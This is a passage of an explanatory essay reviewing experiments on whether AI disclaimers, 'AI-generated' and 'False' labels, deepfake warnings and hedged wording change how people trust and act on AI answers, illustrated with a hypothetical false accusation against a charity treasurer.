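A footer that reads "AI can make mistakes" is even vaguer than "results not typical", from which readers can at least learn that the featured customers did unusually well. In a 2026 review that distinguished between skepticism, verification and reliance, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about hallucinations were among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt but had "the weakest and most mixed effects" of those they reviewed.

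The review covers 18 studies in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a car, diagnosing an illness or planning a trip. Only three tested a general warning, so the review's conclusion about footers rests on little evidence. Most of the others varied something in the answer itself, such as its sources or explanations. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling users where a system tends to fail. In one study they cite, descriptions of an AI's typical errors helped people catch mistakes in three kinds of task. The reviewers call this evidence limited, however, and no study in the review compared high-risk and low-risk subjects to see whether people checked the high-risk answers more carefully.

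Two of the reviewers work at business schools, and the third, Laura O'Laughlin, works at Analysis Group, a consultancy. The paper includes no statement of interests, so readers can't tell whether any of the three has advised a company with a stake in how well AI warnings work. The conclusion doesn't favor AI companies, though, which would presumably prefer a finding that their footers protect people. The review also describes two of the three experiments loosely, which is a better reason to go back to the experiments than a possible conflict of interest.

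The experiments measured trust, agreement or reliance, not what participants thought the AI's answer claimed, so they provide little evidence on the question of meaning that the judge decided in *Walters*.

### A warning for medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, reported a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students considered three ambiguous cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, but only some saw the standard warning. The warning made no significant difference to how much they followed the advice.

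In some ways this was a favourable setting for a warning, since medical students know enough to question a diagnosis and have professional reasons to get it right. But "fail" is a strong word for a null result from a trial of this size. If the researchers split the students evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. It would often have missed a smaller one, and such a short warning should be expected to have only a small effect. Even a slight reduction in reliance could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The cases were also ambiguous, so following the advice was not clearly a mistake, and it is hard to say how students should have responded to the warning.

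### A disclaimer that helped with logic puzzles

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most favourable result for a general warning. The researchers recruited 400 Americans online and asked each of them to answer two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. By design, about half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

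One group read the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. Another read the same advice with an added sentence that began "Remember to verify this information" and explained that the model might not know the full context. Other participants saw the advice either with the model's low-probability words highlighted or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning. The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions when their own first answer was different.

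| Version of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and removing the answer made people less likely to follow both correct and wrong advice. With the disclaimer, they followed less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the correct advice, so they got better at telling the two apart. This is better than the Bayesian argument about generic footers would predict. The disclaimer didn't identify which advice was wrong, but it could prompt people to think again, and someone who rereads a logic puzzle may find the flaw on their own.

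That explanation also limits what the result can show about other claims. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so "verify" could only mean rechecking the reasoning. They also deliberately left out factual questions, whose answers people either know or don't know. A board member who reads that Anna Reyes faced an embezzlement charge has no reasoning to recheck, and can't find out whether the claim is true by rereading it.

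The results for the jars were weaker. The disclaimer made people move less towards the model's estimate, but it did not significantly improve their ability to tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice. Under the strictest of several definitions of reliance, which required a participant to adopt the model's number almost completely, the disclaimer cut reliance on unhelpful advice from 32 to 21 percent and on helpful advice from 47 to 39 percent. Only the fall for unhelpful advice was statistically significant, but the two falls are close enough in size to look like general caution.

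Even the LSAT result is fragile. Bo and colleagues summarized discernment as the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04), the only one of 12 such comparisons in the study to reach significance. They also seem to have used one-sided tests, because they report a p-value of .5 where two groups scored the same, and a two-sided test would have given a value near 1. A two-sided test of the LSAT result would probably give a p-value of about .08.

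The paper reports no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, assuming about 85 answers of each kind per group, the 12-point fall in following wrong advice has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The disclaimer may therefore have prevented anywhere from none to a quarter of the answers from going wrong. Participants' final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

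This experiment measured confidence and opinions of the advice, but not whether people were more aware that it might be wrong. The disclaimer was also the only intervention that significantly improved how people used the advice, though only on one task. It is therefore strange that Blanchard and colleagues describe the experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

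The highlighting result also suggests that specific cautions are not always better than generic ones. The red and pink marks showed which words the model had given a low probability, but an improbable word can appear in a sound argument. Participants were told only that the marks meant uncertainty. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice, and they spent longer on it. A specific caution needs to pick out the claims that are likely to be false, and these marks apparently did not do that well enough to help.

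### Less trust in AI, same belief in the article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the disclaimer that ChatGPT used at the time, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The first experiment had 603 American participants in six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article, written mainly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read an article about a radio host instead. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

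The article shifted participants' opinions toward its position, whether the byline named ChatGPT or an invented human author. The disclaimer, placed after the article, did not significantly change their trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims.

The null result for agreement with the article is more informative than the one for trust. Spearing and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit some effect. For trust, the data fitted "no effect" only 1.57 times as well, which is hardly any evidence. The disclaimer may have changed trust by up to about half a standard deviation, judging by the reported statistics and group sizes. For agreement, the factor was 5.78, which the researchers call moderate evidence that the disclaimer had no effect.

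The estimate for agreement is still imprecise. The reported statistics imply that the article without a disclaimer moved opinions by about 0.64 standard deviations. The best estimate is that the disclaimer reduced this by about 0.07, or a tenth (95 percent interval roughly -0.21 to 0.34). The data are compatible with the disclaimer removing half of the article's influence or increasing it slightly, but they rule out that it cancelled the effect.

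Blanchard and colleagues correctly report in their review that general skepticism towards AI rose in this study while the misinformation kept its influence. The skepticism came from a separate 174-word passage, not from the footer. Participants read this passage before the article, and it explained that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. People who read it trusted AI less, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but agreed with the article about as much as people who had read no warning.

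In a second experiment, with 620 participants, Spearing and colleagues used a longer passage that also described fake statistics and invented experts, both of which ChatGPT had put into a new version of the article. Trust in AI fell again. This time agreement with the article also fell, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = .071). The Bayes factor was 1.40, so the result is unclear. It leans towards a modest benefit and should not be counted as a second demonstration that general skepticism has no effect on belief.

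A 77-word correction after the article reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations, somewhat more than the general passage did, though the difference was not significant. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and gave the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. Participants who read both the general passage and the correction had opinions statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

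Spearing and colleagues suggest that the general passage made people suspicious without giving them the knowledge to find anything wrong. The correction supplied some of that knowledge. Their account also fits the footer results, particularly in the first experiment. A reader told that ChatGPT can make mistakes might look for a mistake, find only a one-sided argument, and conclude that the article was accurate.

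All the economics articles were misleading, so the study cannot show whether any of these messages would also have made people doubt accurate information. Participants also read the text as they might on a news site, rather than in a conversation with a chatbot.

### Risk cards compared with a footer

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a longer warning does more than a short footer. Their experiment on health questions was preregistered, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The final sample was 500 American adults, most of whom already used AI fairly often. A comparison group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of AI.

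Each card briefly described a risk, showed an example health conversation, and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. Some participants read cards based on a general list of AI risks, and others read cards based on a list compiled for health. Half the versions also had cards explaining how language models work, for instance that they generate text from probabilities and often can't trace a statement to a source. All participants then looked at the same five conversations, in which a chatbot answered questions about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

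On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 with only the footer and 2.73 with the cards. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.24 to 0.66), a much more precise estimate than any of those for footers. The cards made people think less of the AI's competence and honesty. People who read them were also less willing to share personal information with it and to follow its advice. Among people who read cards, trust was another 0.26 standard deviations lower (interval 0.05 to 0.46) when the risks were specific to health. The explanations of how models work had a smaller effect, which was not significant in the main test.

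Zhou and colleagues found that the cards lowered trust compared with the footer. They had no group without a disclaimer, so the footer group's score of 3.13 could have been the same without the footer, or the footer may have already lowered it a little.

We also can't attribute the whole difference to what the cards said. The software kept each card on the screen for at least five seconds and asked participants to rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information. Participants also wrote a short reflection after each set. Chatbot companies don't require any of this of their customers. The comparison group skipped the whole exercise instead of reading and rating cards on a neutral subject. After spending several minutes considering the dangers of AI, participants might also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for when asked how much they trusted AI.

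These objections apply less to the comparison between general and health-specific cards, because both groups read cards, waited and wrote reflections, and both sets of cards used health conversations as examples. The extra fall in trust therefore suggests that the content of the warning mattered. The effect is modest, but it is some of the best evidence that a warning about AI works better when it concerns what the reader is about to do.

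Lower trust did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence in making that decision was 3.97 out of 5 with the footer and 3.85 with the cards, which is 0.14 standard deviations lower. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.07. Unlike the null results for footers, this result is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny improvement, though a meaningful fall in confidence is still possible.

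Such a fall would not necessarily be bad, although the researchers had expected good risk information to raise confidence. The participants who knew least about language models had the most confidence when they saw only the footer, so a little more doubt might be an improvement for them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of participants who knew more, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a correction of excessive trust. That is plausible, but they measured knowledge with just two questions and did not test whether anyone became better at telling good health advice from bad. Professionals had not validated the chatbot's five replies either, so there was no correct level of trust to compare with.

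The cards also affected some uses more than others. People who read them were less inclined than the footer group to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help living with a health condition. Both groups preferred the chatbot for companionship. Someone who wants company may believe a warning about false medical claims but find it irrelevant.

### Why footers might have little effect

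People may not see the footer. In the Federal Trade Commission's supplement study, almost nobody mentioned the boxed caveats without prompting, even though these were more prominent than a line of small grey type. But poor visibility cannot easily explain the results of Spearing and colleagues, who presented their text page by page with a minimum time for each page. Most participants probably saw the disclaimer, yet the article kept most of its influence. If anything, a footer should have less effect, because readers also have a whole conversation to attend to.

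Bo and colleagues found that people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who did not. This does not settle whether they read the disclaimer, because reading a single sentence takes only a few seconds. Eye-tracking, which records where people look, would be a much better test. Companies could also hide the footer from a random sample of users and use their logs to count how many people in each group open a cited source or ask a follow-up question about accuracy.

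People may also stop responding to a warning because they have seen it so often, an effect called habituation. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that a constant disclaimer may work best for new users or in short sessions. Their participants saw the disclaimer at most four times. Zhou and colleagues showed people the cards only once and call the long-term effect an open question. Neither experiment could show whether people get used to a warning over weeks or months.

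Habituation might still help explain why the results differ. The disclaimers tested by Spearing and colleagues and by Kıyak and colleagues used the words that ChatGPT users see every day, while the more successful one in the LSAT experiment had unfamiliar wording and came directly after the advice. But it also contained a clearer instruction and accompanied a task that people could check for themselves, so we can't tell which difference mattered. In the cards experiment, frequent AI users responded about as strongly as others, which suggests that experience with chatbots does not make people ignore all warnings.

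A footer may also fail because readers already know that AI can make mistakes. The earlier survey supports this explanation, since 70 percent of Americans thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The written answers that Zhou and colleagues collected support it too. Many participants said they had known that AI could be wrong but not much about how. One had been unaware of "how convincingly it could be presented as facts", and another had thought some of the example replies were fine until the card explained the problem. The cards also lowered trust most among people who knew least about language models, as one would expect if the cards worked by informing people. However, this finding was exploratory and was one of only three significant results among ten such tests.

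Readers may reject new information. Some participants did not believe the examples applied to them. One wrote that the AI on the cards gave much worse answers than any they had used, and another suggested that their ChatGPT was better because they paid $20 a month for it. A footer is too vague to provoke this objection.

One explanation is that readers take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more because of it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports this reaction from an online survey of 52 people, most of them highly educated, who rated short passages on finance, health and AI, some with disclaimers and some without. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence.

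This shows that the reaction exists, but the survey gives little idea of how common it is. The evidence for "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard notice, is even thinner. Todkar asked people to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. For the AI passages, the average was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Across all the passages, the average among people who had seen no disclaimer was also 3.12. They can't have been influenced by a disclaimer they didn't see, so the question evidently did not measure its influence. The survey is a reason to run a larger study that asks people directly what they infer from a disclaimer about the company or the AI.

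The larger experiments offer little support for the honesty explanation. Bo and colleagues' participants found advice less helpful when it came with a disclaimer, and they did not rate it as significantly more accurate. In both of Spearing and colleagues' experiments, a passage about AI's flaws lowered trust. A brief admission might still impress people even if a long list of faults does not. Blanchard and colleagues note that people who recognize a persuasion tactic sometimes trust the speaker more if the tactic seems credible, but they say nobody has studied whether this happens with disclaimers from AI advisers.

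They also point out that the company that posts the disclaimer usually advertises the same product. Promoting a chatbot as reliable invites people to treat its answers as already checked. The American company DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 after advertising its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer. Someone who chose a chatbot because of a claim like that has a reason to discount the disclaimer. Whether advertising changes how people read AI disclaimers is also largely untested.

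The experiments best fit the explanation that readers often have no practical way to act on the warning. The disclaimer seems to have helped with logic puzzles, where people had everything they needed to check the advice. General suspicion helped people reading about economics much less until the researchers told them what was wrong with the argument. People who had read the risk cards seldom wrote how they would check anything. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete.

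If this is correct, a larger or bolder footer would have only limited benefit. A board member who takes the warning seriously still has to find out whether Reyes ever faced a charge, and a link to the court's records would help more with that than bigger type.

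## What labels on individual items do to belief

Unlike a footer, a label on a single item can tell readers which claim to doubt, but only if it addresses the item's accuracy. A provenance label leaves them to infer whether the claim is true. A board member who saw "False" beside the sentence about Anna Reyes would probably know to doubt it, but if the label were "AI-generated", they would have to guess how often AI is wrong about embezzlement charges.

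### Labels about accuracy

*Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed research on the warnings that social media platforms attach to posts that fact-checkers have judged inaccurate, and concluded that these labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread. Readers can reject a label as they can any other claim, but *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that the labels also worked on people who distrust fact-checkers.

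The size of the benefit depends on the label and the content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. A small tag copied from Facebook, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online said which headlines they would consider sharing. A red "FALSE" stamped across the picture lowered the proportion of false headlines they would consider sharing from 29.8 to 16.1 percent. The bolder label probably helped, but the first experiment measured belief and the second measured willingness to share.

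Neither label backfired when the false headline suited the reader's politics. In the sharing experiment, the stamp reduced sharing of such headlines by 17 percentage points, compared with 11 points for headlines that went against the reader's politics.

Some tests have been less favourable to labels. Zhang, a journalism researcher, found that Twitter's warning labels had no direct effect on how credible people found a misleading post about immigration, or on whether they would share it. A label's effect may also depend on who issues it. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but cites an experiment in which warnings from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than warnings from news media, the public or AI.

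### What readers infer from a missing label

Fact-checkers cannot check everything, so a missing label could mean that someone checked the item and found it accurate, or that nobody has checked it. Pennycook and colleagues used Bayes' rule to show that a reader who can't tell which should become somewhat more confident in unlabelled items, including false ones that the fact-checkers missed. They call this the implied truth effect.

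In the first experiment, half of the false headlines carried the "Disputed" tag. The average rating of the untagged false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Both increases were tiny, about a third as large as the effect of the tag itself. The sharing experiment produced larger changes. One group saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, while another also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones.

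| Headlines that people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only stamp used was "FALSE", 38.3 percent of participants thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. When true headlines could also carry a stamp, 16.0 percent thought so, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

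Participants had good reason to draw this inference. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had looked at 75 percent of the headlines. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, each person saw 20 unstamped headlines, of which 16 were true. An unstamped headline therefore had an 80 percent chance of being true, compared with 50 percent for headlines overall. The inference was wrong only for the other four. Despite this side effect, the labels improved discernment. Across all headlines, the gap between sharing of true and false items grew from about 11 percentage points without stamps to 23 with "FALSE" stamps and 26 with both kinds of stamp.

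The danger is greater when labels cover only a small part of the false content. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines would increase belief in false news on average. But if the implied truth effect is a third the size of the warning effect, the threshold is a quarter, because the drop in belief across 25 labelled headlines would equal the rise across 75 unlabelled ones. The threshold calculated from the raw sharing figures is about a third. Both estimates may be too high for ordinary social media, where people who assume that most posts haven't been checked should infer less from a missing label.

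Later evidence on the effect is mixed. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that neither "False" labels nor "AI-generated" labels significantly changed how people rated unlabelled headlines. But this is weak evidence against the effect. In the group with "False" labels, every false headline was labelled, so none could gain credibility from lacking a label. An "AI-generated" label gives readers less reason than a "False" label does to think that someone has verified the unlabelled headlines. In the second of the two experiments, the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as small as the one in the "Disputed" experiment.

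Warnings can also make people trust other content less. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong on fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation and news coverage of the problem. All three are meant to reduce false beliefs, but they also risked making people more suspicious of true information. Perhaps some readers take a warning to mean that someone is checking, while others conclude that falsehoods are widespread.

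### What "AI-generated" leads readers to infer

Altay and Gilardi tested "AI-generated" labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first experiment, the label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for "False". The "AI-generated" label had about the same effect on true headlines as on false ones, and it also lowered ratings of headlines written by people. Like the generic warning in the earlier table of 100 answers, it reduced acceptance without helping readers tell true from false.

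Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as slightly more accurate than the journalists' originals. The label roughly cancelled that advantage.

The second experiment tested why the label lowers belief. The label had no significant effect when participants read that "AI-generated" meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about as much when they got no definition. Most people apparently assume that AI did everything. This will often be wrong for material from a news organization, so the label can mislead readers about how an article was produced.

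In tests published in 2025, these labels generally lowered belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most earlier experiments. The label reduced perceived accuracy but had "limited broader effects", in the words of the paper's full title. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on AI-generated images. Belief in what the images implied fell by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, while willingness to share them fell less, by 0.15 and 0.11.

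The Debrief, a news site, describes a study in which an AI label seemed to make false claims more credible, because some people take a machine's involvement as a sign of objectivity. A news summary is weak evidence against several experiments that found the opposite, but the effect is possible because readers interpret the label through their own view of AI.

### Believing the label and the argument

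Readers can accept that AI wrote something and be persuaded by it anyway. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" wrote their message, others read that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

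The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People told that AI was the author changed their views almost exactly as much as people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95 percent interval -1.73 to 1.96), even though 94.6 percent of them believed the label. The label might have removed up to about a fifth of the messages' influence, but not more. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants were a partial exception, responding less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

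This result is to be expected if people judge an argument by its reasons, since a case for paying athletes is as good or bad as its evidence, whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the factual errors in the messages, so readers who ignored the label weren't being misled. And "expert AI model" is a flattering description that a cautious provider wouldn't use as a warning. The experiment is good evidence that provenance labels don't stop people from responding to sound arguments, but it didn't test whether labels protect people from false ones.

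Other studies have found a penalty for AI authorship, but they often measured something other than a change in people's views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. That experiment measured opinions of the message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues compared people's support for a policy before and after reading. In another experiment in the survey, people considered a source less competent once they knew it was AI, but their opinion of the advice and their intention to use it did not change.

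Because the sentence about Reyes contains no argument, its credibility depends entirely on whether the source knows what happened. A label that undermines the source should therefore matter more. The same is true of an image, which is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it.

### A confession that never happened

A deepfake, a video in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they did not, is an extreme case because it provides no evidence once viewers know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether viewers then disregard it.

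In their first experiment, 175 American participants watched a video of John Carter, a fictional local official, talking in a bar. One group first read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", then heard Carter appear to admit that he had taken a bribe. A control group got no warning, and slot machine noise covered the incriminating words in their version. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from -3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle. The average rating was 0.87 after the flagged deepfake and -0.40 in the control group. People who had seen the deepfake also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

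Of the 75 people who read the warning, 52 said the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them said they thought Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video.

The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a real video with the same script and a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The ratings below all use a scale from -3 to +3. The control group's guilt rating was -0.29.

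| Warning before the video | Carter's guilt, after the deepfake | Carter's guilt, after the real video | Belief that the deepfake was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 |

Both the specific and the generic warning removed a good part of the deepfake's influence, even though the generic one did not make people any more likely to call the video fake. This fits poorly with the view that specific cautions work better, but with only 34 to 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The generic warning was also more noticeable than a chatbot's footer, since it came right before the only video and included an explanation of deepfakes. Still, a general reminder evidently can make people hesitate to condemn someone. It also made them hesitate over the genuine confession,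 which is why Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings.

The specific warning was false when it appeared before the real video, but many people believed it anyway. A guilty official could therefore benefit from having genuine footage flagged as fake, so accuracy labels need to be correct.

A third experiment replaced the bribery story with one about a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating a burger. Among those who saw the deepfake, 87.5 percent believed the story because of the video when they got no warning, compared with 56.0 percent when they got the specific warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a specific warning only partly reduced judgments of guilt. Undermining the credibility of the witness in the video did not make the warning more effective.

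There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, Carter is fictional, so some participants may have answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. Second, the people who "believed the warning" may not have been sure the video was fake, because the researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together. Someone who thinks a video is only maybe fake has some reason to think that Carter is maybe guilty, and 0.87 is just below "maybe yes".

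The experiments therefore provide convincing evidence that a warning does not fully undo the video's effect on viewers, though the evidence is weaker for viewers who are certain the video is fake.

### A damaging claim about a real person

The relevant comparison for someone in Reyes's position is between readers who saw a labeled accusation and readers who never saw it. In the second experiment, 47 percent of people who saw the flagged deepfake thought Carter guilty because of it, compared with 10 percent of the control group, who could not hear the incriminating words. Even with a label, the sentence about Reyes might leave similar suspicion among the board members. The percentages would differ, since a sentence is less vivid than a filmed confession and the board members know her, but she could lose the post over even slight suspicion.

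Readers also have fewer clues to confirm a warning label on text than on video, because a fluent false sentence has no visual flaws. When participants in the first experiment explained why they thought the video was fake, more of them mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw, than mentioned the warning.

People tend to find a statement truer when they have seen it before. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that this happened whether the statement had first appeared as advertising or as a scientific study, but not when people concentrated on accuracy. This suggests that a "False" label might stay effective longer than an "AI-generated" label because it directs attention to accuracy, though the experiment did not test those labels.

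Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes instead of relying on labels. That seems right for false accusations against identifiable people. The Munich court likewise ordered Google to stop showing the scam accusation. But removing an accusation that turns out to be true also does harm, so removal requires at least as much certainty as a label.

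### Who could label an AI answer

An "AI-generated" label would add nothing to a chatbot's answer, because the user already knows where it came from. An accuracy label would be much more useful, but someone must first know that the claim is false. On social media, many people see the same post, so one fact-check can warn everyone who sees it later. Even there, labeling can be slow: Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook needed more than three days to tag an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, who may act on it within minutes.

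The provider usually doesn't know at that moment that the answer is wrong. If it did, it could leave the accusation out. The main exceptions are falsehoods that someone has already complained about and gaps that the system can detect, like the unopened link in *Walters*.

A provider could have a second AI model flag doubtful claims. If it caught two of the ten false answers in every hundred and flagged no true ones, the error rate among the unflagged answers would fall only from 10 to about 8 percent. Users might still take the missing flag as a sign that someone had checked the answer, as more than a third of participants did with the missing "FALSE" stamp. A possible remedy, based on the "TRUE" stamps, is to mark the claims that the system has matched to a reliable source, such as a court record, and leave the rest unmarked so that users can see they weren't checked. Unchecked true claims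 would lose some credibility, as the unstamped true headlines did. But a board member who saw no mark beside the charge against Reyes would have less reason to assume that someone had looked it up.

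## How wording inside the answer changes its reading

A chatbot can also express doubt in the sentence itself. Suppose an answer about Anna Reyes makes four claims: she has been treasurer since 2019, her charity runs a food bank, it raised $200,000 last year, and she faced an embezzlement charge in 2021. A disclaimer in the footer applies equally to all four, so a reader who takes it seriously has to doubt her job title as much as the charge. If only the last claim begins "I'm not sure, but", the doubt applies only to the charge. Because this hedge is part of the claim, anyone who repeats the sentence accurately also repeats the doubt, but they can easily leave out a footer.

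A hedged accusation is still an accusation, because "I'm not sure, but", like "in my opinion" in *Milkovich*, suggests that the speaker has some reason to suspect Reyes. Readers also may not know how much of an answer a hedge covers. A hedge at the start of a long answer might apply to the first sentence or to everything that follows.

### Hedges in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of hedges in AI answers. They had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The hedge was either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."),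 and the rest of the text stayed the same. All participants could search the web.

| | Plain answers | Some first-person hedges | Some impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

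All the differences between first-person hedges and plain answers were statistically significant, and none of those between impersonal hedges and plain answers were. Design guidance from Microsoft, where four of the five researchers worked, now recommends first-person hedges, though it warns that such measures can backfire and need testing. But the evidence for preferring "I'm" to "It's" is weak. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their desire to use the system. When the researchers compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement, lowering it from 84.7 to 70.9 percent. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5 to 73.4 percent, which was not a significant drop.

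The gain in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. If people had simply trusted hedged answers less, they would have rejected right and wrong ones equally often, and their scores would not have changed. By a rough calculation from the averages, first-person hedges cut agreement with wrong answers from about 67 to 52 percent and hardly affected agreement with right ones. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attribute the gain to less reliance on wrong answers.

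The likely explanation is that hedges led people to check the answers themselves. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. Searching helped because this AI was right only half the time, and people without it did better than people with it. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, random hedges would mostly waste readers' time and might lead some of them to reject correct answers.

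The hedges may also have made people warier in general. Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6 percent) as on hedged ones (75.7 percent), but they had more confidence in the AI on unhedged answers (3.88) than on hedged ones (3.44). Their doubt fell mainly on the hedged claims, as the theory predicts, but the benefit seems to have extended to the unhedged answers too. The disclaimer in the experiment by Bo and colleagues helped people with logic puzzles in a similar way.

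*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports much larger effects from a trivia task in which people chose whether to rely on an answer or look it up. They relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent of those that began "I am certain it's". The medical participants had to answer yes or no and could agree with the AI after checking, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The trivia figures are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

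### What readers infer about the model's confidence

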